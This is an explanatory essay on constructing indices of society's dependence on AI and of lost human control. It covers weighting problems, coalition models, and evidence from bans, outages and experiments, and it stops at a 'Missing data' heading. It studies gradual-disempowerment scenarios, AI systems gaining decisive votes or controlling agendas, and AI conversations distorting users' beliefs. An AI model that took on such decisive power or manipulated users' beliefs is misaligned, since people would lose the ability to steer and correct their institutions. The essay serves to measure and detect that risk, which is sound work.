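# Building a single index of society's dependence on AI without arbitrary weights

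## What a composite index is and where arbitrary choices enter

A composite index is a single number computed from several indicators by a stated formula. An indicator is one measured quantity, such as life expectancy or the share of loan applications that an AI system decides. The best-known composite index is probably the Human Development Index, which the United Nations launched in 1990 and which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. People build such indices because concepts like competitiveness, sustainability and good governance have no single measure, and because one figure per country is easier to follow than a long table. The alternative is a dashboard, which shows the indicators side by side with no total. People who prefer dashboards object mainly that combining the indicators requires deciding how much each one counts, and that these decisions are arbitrary.

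This index would measure a society's dependence on AI, meaning how much the society would lose, and how poorly it could recover, if AI became unavailable. The objection that composite indices rest on arbitrary choices is stronger for this index than for most, because dependence on AI is a new concept with no settled way of measuring it.

### The vocabulary and the ten steps

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote together with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. (The handbook's term is "composite indicator"; it means the same thing as composite index.) It divides the work into ten steps:

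1. Theoretical framework: define what the index should measure and what its parts are.
2. Data selection: choose indicators for their relevance, quality and coverage.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the gaps, and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: check which indicators move together and whether that fits the framework.
5. Normalisation: convert indicators with different units to a common scale.
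6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each indicator counts and which formula combines them.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other choices and find the ones that move the results.
8. Back to the data: take the score apart to see which indicators drive it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with other measures it ought to agree with.
10. Visualisation: present the results so that readers interpret them correctly.

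The steps are ideally done in this order, but some take longer than others. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.

Steps five and six contain most of the arithmetic. The usual form of normalisation picks two goalposts, the values of the indicator that will count as 0 and as 100, and places everything else in proportion between them:

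score = 100 × (value − low goalpost) / (high goalpost − low goalpost)

With goalposts of 0 and 40, a raw value of 12 becomes a score of 30. The builder then multiplies each score by a weight, and an aggregation rule turns the results into one number. The most common rule is the weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

index = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3)

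Other rules exist, for example taking only the worst score.

In a weighted average, weights determine how much a change in one indicator offsets a change in another, though most people read them as statements of importance. If one indicator has a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1, a one-point rise in the first cancels a six-point fall in the second, whether or not the builder considered that trade-off. This is why Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, treat setting weights as a value judgement, and ask builders to choose weights with the resulting trade-offs in mind and to state them openly enough for the public to scrutinise.

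### Why anyone wants to measure this

Much of the interest in measuring society's dependence on AI comes from the argument that people could gradually lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to the economy, culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that these systems work tolerably well for people today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, cannot neglect those citizens for long. If AI takes over most of the labour and thinking, that need disappears and deliberate steering weakens too. Firms and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to rivals that do not. Losses of influence also spread between systems, since economic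 power can be used to gain political and cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

Ordinary statistics might not reveal a loss of human control. In the milder version of the scenario, output grows, public services improve and people may stay rich, while their say in what the economy produces shrinks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry, that control may decrease so subtly that people notice only after they have ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want ways to detect and quantify the loss. Their suggestions include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that comes from AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand the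 law. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against, and they leave open how to tell useful help from displacement and where the critical thresholds lie.

This argument is about what may happen, and a reader who doubts it can still want the measurement. A good series of figures would be one of the few ways to find out whether dependence on AI is growing and, if so, whether it is growing in a form that people could reverse.

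Neither the proposal nor *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects similar indicators, has a rule for combining the metrics. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues plan a composite index of a related subject, the distribution of power among AI companies, governments, the public and others, but they have deliberately stopped at the first of the ten steps and propose that panels of experts settle the rest. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) survey the established AI indices in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and list indices of AI capacity, of governments' readiness to use AI and of AI governance, but none of dependence.

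### Three fictitious countries

An invented example with three indicators illustrates the problem with weights. Each indicator is already scaled from 0 to 100, and a higher score means greater dependence on AI.

Use is the extent to which AI takes part in consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. Withdrawal loss is the share of output or function that the country would lose if AI became unavailable. Missing fallback is the share of essential functions with no tested human fallback. The index includes missing fallback because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains, an organisation with no workable alternative to an AI system can find it very hard to intervene, even if it keeps legal authority over the system and physical access to the off switch. Tested procedures and people who still know how to do the work make an interruption less harmful.

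| Country | Use | Withdrawal loss | Missing fallback | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 80 | 46.7 |

Country A uses AI for nearly everything but could manage fairly well without it. Country B is in the middle on every measure. Country C uses AI less than the others and would lose the least output without it, but it no longer maintains its fallbacks. With equal weights, A and B tie for most dependent, and C scores slightly lower.

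Other weights produce other answers:

| Weights (use / withdrawal loss / missing fallback) | A | B | C | Most dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 90 | 50 | 40 | A |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | B |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 | C |
| 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 54 | 50 | 46 | A |
| 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 48 | 50 | 44 | B |
| 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.45 | 48 | 50 | 53 | C |

The first three rows put all the weight on one indicator, and each country ranks first once. Those weights are extreme, but the last three rows use moderate weights that a committee could agree on, and they still put a different country first each time. Small changes in the weights can reorder the countries because A's index equals 30 plus 60 times the weight on use, while B's index is 50 whatever the weights. A therefore ranks above B when the weight on use exceeds one third, and the two tie under equal weights.

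The example was constructed to make the weights matter. If the three indicators rose and fell together across countries, the weights would matter much less, and with perfect correlation they would not affect the ranking at all. Real data usually fall somewhere in between. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods on ten invented countries and finds that most give similar rankings. The rankings differed mainly for countries with lopsided profiles and for methods that derive their weights from the data. A and C have lopsided profiles, and it seems plausible that real countries would too, since a government can adopt AI quickly whether or not it maintains its fallbacks.

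### What makes a weight arbitrary

A weight is arbitrary when another value would be equally defensible, nothing in the data or the purpose of the index favors either value, and the choice between them changes the result. A weight that someone chose is not arbitrary unless all three conditions hold.

A composite index can have weights that are not arbitrary. GDP, for example, combines goods and services as different as steel and haircuts by weighting them at market prices. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) considers those weights defensible because economists have a theory of what prices measure in competitive markets and of how to correct them where markets fail. Anyone proposing different weights would have to argue against that theory. Ravallion contrasts GDP with what he calls mashup indices, whose producers choose the components and weights more or less freely, constrained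 only by the available data. An index of AI dependence would be a mashup too, unless its builder found a basis for its weights as defensible as market prices are for GDP.

A weight can also be hard to justify but have little effect on the results. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how well prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, and gives its two heaviest categories 20% each. Weighting all categories equally, at 16.7% each, produces a ranking with a rank correlation of 0.995 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order, and moves only one country to a different tier. But a high correlation doesn't rule out large changes for individual countries. Ravallion cites the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, where an alternative weighting correlated at 0.982 with the published one and still moved one country from about 50th place to about 80th.

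The Human Development Index gives one third of the weight each to health, education and income. Ravallion calls this equal weighting "an arbitrary judgment", and it had not changed after twenty years of public debate when he wrote. According to *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, more than two thirds of the improvements that countries recorded on the index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to alternative weights.

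The *Global Index on Responsible AI* is a more recent example and closer to the subject. It gives 60% of the weight to government AI policy, 10% to the engagement of civil society organisations and 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law. The weights date from the first edition, for which members of the core team each distributed 100 points across the parts of the index. Adeleke and colleagues justify them by saying that governments are the main drivers of responsible AI and that the data on civil society are patchier. These are decent reasons for giving policy more weight than civil society, but they don't explain why policy should get 60% rather than 50%, or civil society 10% rather than 20%. Such choices affect some countries' ranks more than others. When auditors recomputed the index with different weights and normalisation methods, and set aside each country's most extreme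 ranks, Norway always came first, while China, officially 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd.

The invented countries raise the same difficulty. One builder could defend a weight of 0.40 on use because use comes earliest and is the easiest to observe. Another could defend 0.45 on missing fallback because a country without a fallback cannot reverse its dependence. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies a specific weight, and the choice of weights determines which country ranks first.

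The OECD handbook accepts that no objective method for setting weights exists, but says a composite index can still be valid if the builder states the aims at the outset, documents every choice and tests the result. Such openness is surely necessary, but it is probably not enough, because publishing a weight lets readers dispute it without giving them any reason to accept it.

Arbitrary choices also enter through the method of combining indicators and the definition of dependence. If the builder scores each country by its worst indicator instead of averaging, A gets 90, C gets 80 and B gets 50, so A and B no longer tie. The definition can matter even more. If the builder decides that heavy use of AI is not in itself dependence, drops that indicator and averages the other two with equal weights, B and C score 50 each, and A falls from shared first place to last with 30.

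## Defining dependence and lost control

In the invented example, Country A ranks first or last depending on whether heavy use of AI counts as dependence. Heavy use shouldn't count, because it doesn't show what a society would lose without AI. A dependence index should include use at most as a stand-in, where nobody knows what that loss would be. Loss of human control differs from both use and dependence. It is a decline in people's ability to decide or reverse outcomes, whether or not they benefit from AI.

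Indices probably mix use, dependence and lost control because the three often occur together, but they don't always. A translator who runs every text through an AI system, but could work almost as fast without it tomorrow, uses AI heavily and depends on it little. A hospital that can't read its scans without AI depends on it, though its doctors may still set the rules, overrule the system and choose its replacement. A welfare office might let an AI system pick which claimants to investigate. If the staff could easily go back to picking by hand, the office hardly depends on AI, but it has given up control of that decision for as long as nobody checks the picks.

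### Why adoption figures are not enough

Adoption is the easiest of these to count, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest several metrics for it, such as AI's share of GDP. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* (January 2026) that such figures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. He gives the example of a world where everyone has AI write all of their code. These people may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting more done. To find out which, Krueger suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given sector, and he lists other signs to look for.

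One sign of lost control is rubber-stamping, where people approve an AI system's decisions without judging them. An auditor can test for this by planting plainly flawed decisions in reviewers' ordinary work. If a loan department's staff stop only 10 of 50, the other 80% get through with human approval. The auditor also needs a baseline, because staff might miss 30% of the same cases even without an AI recommendation.

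Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a case that shows how little review a formal approval can involve. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement, and the company's chief executive lost the job over it. The slogan allegedly came from a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, some reportedly without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. Planted cases would probably have exposed the unopened attachments, but not the late addition. A commenter on Krueger's post names other failures that the test misses, such as staff who keep quiet about a problem because they fear liability, or an organisation that is slow to act on a correct warning.

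Krueger would also count people's reports that they have less say as evidence. Such reports seem to be weak evidence for gradual losses. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that losing agency might feel like a convenience or a relief, in which case people would not report it.

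The remaining sign is that people can no longer predict important features of a system's behaviour. Krueger contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from what comes out. Having many options is not enough for control if people can't predict what each will do. For example, a person holding a remote control for the universe is not very powerful if the buttons are unlabelled. An auditor can at least test prediction by asking staff to forecast a system's decisions on a batch of cases and scoring the forecasts.

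All of these signs concern control. A hospital may still be unable to function without an AI system even if its doctors catch every planted error and predict the system's behavior well.

### What a society would lose without AI

Dependence is a counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happens with what would happen under other conditions. Withdrawal loss expresses it as a share:

withdrawal loss = (output with AI − output without AI) / output with AI

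Measured dependence on AI varies with how long people have been without it, so the index needs at least two readings, one immediately after withdrawal and one after people have had time to adapt. Suppose a hospital department reads 1,000 scans a week with AI, an insurance office settles 1,000 claims a week with AI, and both lose their AI systems. The index would use the number of scans read and claims settled right after the loss, and again once staff have had time to adapt.

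| | With AI | First week without | Six months later | Immediate loss | Loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital department | 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 40% | 10% |
| Insurance office | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 30% | 30% |

The hospital loses more output at first, but it hires and retrains people and recovers most of it. The insurance office never recovers, because the people who knew how to assess a claim have retired and nobody is left to teach new staff. The immediate loss shows how harmful a two-day outage would be, but judging whether society can ever go back to working without AI requires looking at the later loss.

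Output without AI also differs from output before AI. If the hospital read 800 scans a week before it bought the system, and nothing else has changed, AI added 200 scans, or 20% of present output. Withdrawing AI would reduce output by 400 scans, because the hospital has also lost the capacity to read 200 scans that it used to read without AI. The loss from withdrawal therefore includes both a benefit of AI, which nobody should want to reduce, and an erosion of skills and staffing, which is what most people worry about. Reporting the two parts separately is worthwhile where figures from before adoption exist.

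The measure of output has to include quality. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring staff. If output were measured only by the number of conversations, withdrawing the assistant would have looked like a large loss, even though it might have improved service in the unusual cases.

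Summing individual users' losses would understate a society's loss. Colleagues can cover for one clerk who loses access to AI, but nobody can cover if every clerk in the country loses it on the same day. The builder of the index should therefore define withdrawal as simultaneous across a whole sector or country, even though most experiments will involve single users or firms. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks when individual dependence adds up to institutions in which people remain formally accountable but have less control, and leaves the question to further research.

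The builder must also say which AI systems are withdrawn. Substitutability is how readily another supplier's system, older software or people can take over an AI system's work. A firm that can switch suppliers in an afternoon loses almost nothing if one supplier fails, but may lose 40% of its output if all of them do. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software, which Chin and colleagues cite as a sign of fragility. Switching also helps less than it seems to if the rival models share training data and therefore blind spots. An index should therefore give separate figures for losing one supplier and losing all AI.

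Reversibility is whether people could restore the earlier way of working, how long this would take and how much it would cost. The loss after adapting partly measures this, because it reflects how much output comes back within a fixed time. It doesn't measure the cost or whether anyone has the authority to order the change. Klarna could plan to rehire because people with the right skills were still looking for work. That would have been less likely if every company had made the same cuts ten years earlier.

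### Who can settle a decision

To define lost control, the index builder needs to know who can decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to address this in their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the decision.

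The three proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which decisions), the size of minimal coalitions, and their composition (how many of their members are human).

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. We can now replace the members with AI systems, one at a time.

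| AI members | Minimal coalitions with humans only | Mixed | With no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, AI holds 40% of the seats, but every minimal coalition still includes a human. Once a third member is AI, the AI members can settle a decision by themselves and the humans no longer can. The number of minimal coalitions without a human is one with three AI members, four with four, and ten with five. AI's share of the seats rises by 20 percentage points with each added AI member, so an adoption figure based on seats would show steady growth and no threshold.

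The count assumes that members vote independently, which may be wrong for AI. If the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one human to agree with them, while the humans need all three of their votes to win without them. The table would still show no winning coalition without a human, so a builder would have to record which members vote as a bloc.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. If two of the committee's five members leave and it automates their work instead of filling their seats, two votes become enough for a majority. In another, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain deciding power, as in the table.

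In the pathway called agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Suppose an AI system shortlists three candidates from 400 applicants, and a committee of five humans appoints one of them. All ten minimal coalitions are human, yet no majority can appoint an applicant the AI system left out. To capture this in the index, the builder has to treat the shortlisting as a separate decision in which the AI system alone is decisive. I expect agenda control to be the most common of the three pathways in practice and the hardest to count, since few organisations keep records of what their systems filtered out.

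The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee with five AI members has ten minimal coalitions, so it is not in this state unless those members act as one. A human autocrat who decides everything alone would also fit the description. The size and number of coalitions indicate how concentrated power is, but telling whether people hold it requires knowing who the members are.

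Boudreaux recommends monitoring trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A falling override rate could mean either that staff have stopped checking or that the system has improved. Krueger's planted cases would help distinguish the two, because the auditor knows which recommendations are wrong.

### Deciding and getting results

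Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that come about without any action don't count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Their account has four aspects:

- Goal setting: people can choose goals and change them later.
- The control loop: they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, repeatedly.
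- Requisite variety: they have enough capacity for the disturbances they meet. A heating system that works in mild weather and fails in a blizzard lacks it.
- Goal alignment: the parts of an organisation pursue goals that serve the goals of the whole.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges still decide every case, so a count of decisive coalitions would not change, but the courts have become worse at finding out what happened, which is a failure of requisite variety.

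The two accounts also differ on where goals come from. The coalition model covers how people's choices become decisions, so a vote would count as human even if AI had shaped what the voter wanted. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they switched it off. No participant lost a vote, and whether they lost control is debatable, since people's opinions change for many reasons. But an index made only of coalition counts could not detect any such loss.

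Coalitions are much easier to count, however. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean, and they stress that control depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company can control when parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. This approach suits the analysis of a single organisation but makes countries hard to compare, because a country with modest goals would seem to have a lot of control. An index builder could reduce the problem by fixing a list of goals in advance, such as paying benefits correctly or keeping the power on, and assessing every country against it. The index could then use coalition counts to measure who decides and success rates on the listed goals to measure whether the decisions work.

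### What the indicators have to do with the concept

Indicators can relate to a concept in two ways, and the difference affects what we can learn about weights from the data. In reflective measurement, the concept causes the indicators. *Formative and Reflective Models* explains that a change in the underlying quantity changes the indicators, but tampering with an indicator does not change the quantity. Temperature is the usual example. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, but warming one thermometer in your hand does not heat the room.

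In formative measurement, the indicators make up the concept. *Indexing vs. Measuring* gives socioeconomic status as an example. Someone who moves to a better-paid job gains status because their income rises, and no hidden quantity called status raised the income first. The article proposes reserving "measurement" for reflective models and calling formative ones index models.

Written out, the two models run in opposite directions:

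reflective: indicator = (loading × concept) + error

formative: concept = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + … + remainder

An indicator's loading is how strongly it responds to the concept. In the formative model, the indicators have no error terms of their own (*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, 2025), and the remainder stands for whatever part of the concept they leave out. A composite index usually drops the remainder too and fixes the weights in advance.

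Dependence fits the formative model better than the reflective one. If a country trains nurses to triage patients without AI, its missing fallback score drops, and that directly makes the country less dependent, without first changing some underlying level of dependence. There is also no reason to expect the indicators to rise and fall together. Country C's withdrawal loss of 20 and missing fallback of 80 would look like a measurement error under a reflective model, but a formative model treats them as describing a country that gets little from AI and has neglected its backups.

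When ten thermometers measure the same temperature, a reading that disagrees with all the others is suspect, and removing one thermometer changes little. In a formative index, indicators may disagree for good reasons, and dropping one changes what the index is about, a point that *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators in order to compute factor score* (2016) makes about formative indicators in general. Correlations between formative indicators also can't by themselves reveal the right weights. In a reflective model, the indicators that correlate most strongly with the rest are plausibly the best guides to the common cause. Dependence has no such common cause, so the builder has to base the weights on what they mean by dependence and why it matters.

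The reflective model is still useful within a single indicator. For example, five survey questions about whether staff could do their jobs without AI probably all reflect their remaining skill, so if the answers to one question are inconsistent with the answers to the other four, that question may be flawed.

Formative measurement is controversial among specialists. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call their paper *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* a minority report. Critics would rather treat each component as a separate concept and measure it with several reflective indicators. This is good advice for measuring the components of AI dependence, but an index also needs a way to combine them.

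VanderWeele (2020) raises a harder objection in *Constructed measures and causal inference*. He argues that data will often violate both models, because the effects usually come from several things rather than one. Countries B and C, for example, have the same score once the builder drops use from the index, but in an outage B would lose half its output at once, while C would lose a fifth and then have trouble restoring its essential functions. No choice of model prevents countries with the same score from having such different emergencies, so the builder can only publish the components next to the total.

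### One index or two

There is a case for combining dependence and lost control. *Tracking AI Influence* presents them as one process, in which AI becomes indispensable while human participation declines. Dependence also makes control harder to regain. Boudreaux says people might fail to take back decisions even if they had the opportunity, because they lack the skills and expertise or because of the cost of removing AI systems from the institutions that use them.

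Dependence can cause a loss of control, but it is not part of that loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Modern societies could barely function without electricity, for example, yet hardly anyone thinks this has weakened the authority of parliaments. Control can also be lost without much dependence. The welfare office has lost control of a decision, though it could return to the old method within a week.

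Averaging dependence and lost control into one score would hide which problem a country has. If one country scores 80 for dependence and 20 for lost control, and another scores 20 and 80, both average 50. The first needs backup procedures and trained staff, while the second needs to return decisions to people who are already able to make them. A combined index would also tend to count reversibility twice, because trained staff both reduce the loss if AI is withdrawn and help people take decisions back from it.

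Kim and colleagues face the same choice over power. They list treating power as a single number among the known pitfalls of measuring it, but still plan a composite index, partly because single figures have influenced policy. That is a reason to use few numbers, but hardly a reason to use only one. Two indices seem better here. The dependence index would combine withdrawal losses, substitutability and missing fallbacks, and the lost-control index would combine coalition counts and the results of planted cases. Fallback staff would count only in the dependence index, and the control score could have a note beside it on how much a country's dependence would hinder regaining control.

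## Choosing indicators and putting them on one scale

Most available figures on AI describe use, because that is what statistical offices count. Evidence on dependence comes mainly from occasions when people lost access to AI, and it covers few occupations and countries. There is even less evidence on control. Anyone building an index has to work with these gaps and then put percentages, hours and error rates on one scale.

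### Adoption surveys

The share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the official portal data.europa.eu, and it exceeded 60% in the information and communication sector. The surveys behind these figures cover every member state every year, which no study of dependence or control does. But they measure only use, because any firm that uses at least one AI technology counts as an adopter.

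Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, yet two years after ChatGPT's launch the effects on earnings and hours were at most 2%. Danish firms might still struggle to do without AI, because employers had reorganised tasks around it and those changes may be hard to reverse.

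### What happened when people lost access

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

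If output fell by 8% in Italy and by 2% elsewhere, the ban would account for 6 percentage points. Two research teams applied this method to GitHub, where programmers publish and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users over a few days. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used a different outcome. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for four months.

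| Analysis | Period | Outcome | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Days around the ban | Chance of releasing software | Fell for two business days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Four working days before and after | Chance of any output on a given day | Rose about 10% among less experienced users for two business days |
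| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after | New projects, code changes and proposed changes | Fell 6.4% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's errors may have been slowing down less experienced users, but Bonabi and colleagues found that access raised beginners' productivity the most. They object that Kreitmeir and Raschky's four-day window is too short for work that runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Bonabi and colleagues' longer window seems a better guide to dependence, although it leaves more time for unrelated differences between countries to affect the result.

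The 6.4% is a direct but probably low estimate of withdrawal loss. GitHub's own coding assistant and rival chatbots stayed available, and developers could get around the ban with software that hides their location. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had had time to lose skills. The study also found that developers' uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which hints at slower effects.

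Outages provide more recent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers and compared them with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% on the second day, 66% on the third and 123% on the fourth, as delayed work came out. The loss over the four days was about 15%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 31%.

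Programs already running kept trading as usual. These traders therefore depend on AI to write software but can run it without AI. Unlike the hospital that loses most in the first week, a firm like this loses little at first and more as its software goes out of date, so an index that measured only immediate losses would miss most of its dependence. The outages also cut off only one or two suppliers, and the blockchain doesn't record which traders switched to another.

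People who benefit greatly from AI may not lose much when it is taken away. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down, apparently because they had learned its routines.

Losing all suppliers at once is rarer. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the three services had outages at the same time on 3 September 2026. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) adds Gemini and remarks that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. By the times it gives, Claude's and ChatGPT's problems overlapped for about an hour and a half. Most work can wait that long, so we can learn little from the episode about a longer withdrawal.

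Outage counts are a poor substitute for such estimates. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of problem reports from American users of four AI services. Days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports for the whole period. A service that gains users will pass that threshold more easily in later months, even if its reliability and its users' dependence stay the same.

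### People who don't want to work without AI

Experiments can measure withdrawal loss more cleanly than outages if people agree to take part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 57 experienced developers list their tasks, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had joined an earlier experiment and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

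A hypothetical developer with ten tasks illustrates the bias. Six tasks take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and the other four take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI reduces the total from 140 hours to 62, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving is 10%. For a fixed number of hours, the percentage of time saved equals the withdrawal loss. The more people depend on AI, the more tasks they are likely to withhold, and the more this design underestimates their dependence.

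The refusals could themselves become an indicator, such as the share of tasks that people won't do without AI at a given wage. The definition has to include the wage because METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour and thinks this contributed to the refusals. Such an indicator would mix dependence with preference, since people may refuse work that they could still do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

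Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. The ten participants whose data they analysed wrote 200 entries. Some participants postponed tasks until the study was over, accepted lower quality or worked overtime. Oh and colleagues had recruited people who scored as dependent, so the study can't show how common these responses are. It does show that a plain count of output would treat postponed work as lost and miss the overtime and the drop in quality.

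### Evidence on control

The largest study of control so far concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgments or personal decisions. They mostly rated the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, because a transcript seldom reveals the user's own values.

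| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that conflict with the user's values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, society and culture | about 5% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

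Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer than for distorted beliefs, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard the figures for actual distortion as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

An index should use the rate for each domain rather than the overall rate. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, so the overall rate would fall if people did more coding with AI, even if they sought relationship advice just as they had before. The study also rates reliance on a scale from users who function normally without AI to users who can't get through the day without it. This scale measures dependence, but only as far as people reveal it in a chat. None of these figures measure who makes the decisions in a company or a ministry.

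Data on how often people override AI would come closer, but they exist mainly for single workplaces. In one customer-support operation, agents adopted about 38% of the replies an AI system suggested. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that such acceptance rates are hard to interpret because they include cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone.

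Suppose two benefits officers each end up agreeing with an AI system on 90 of 100 claims. The first had reached the same decision independently on all 90, and never gave way on the other 10. The second had agreed on only 50 and switched to the AI's answer on 40 of the other 50. Their acceptance rates are identical, but their switch fractions, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, are 0% and 80%. For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

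weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If an officer first estimates a claim at €100, sees an AI estimate of €200 and settles on €175, the weight of advice is 0.75. Both measures require people to record a judgment before they see the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the measures don't work for conversations with language models, where a person may accept the AI's framing but reject its conclusion. The measures should still work for separate decisions such as loans and benefits, especially when combined with planted errors.

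### Missing data

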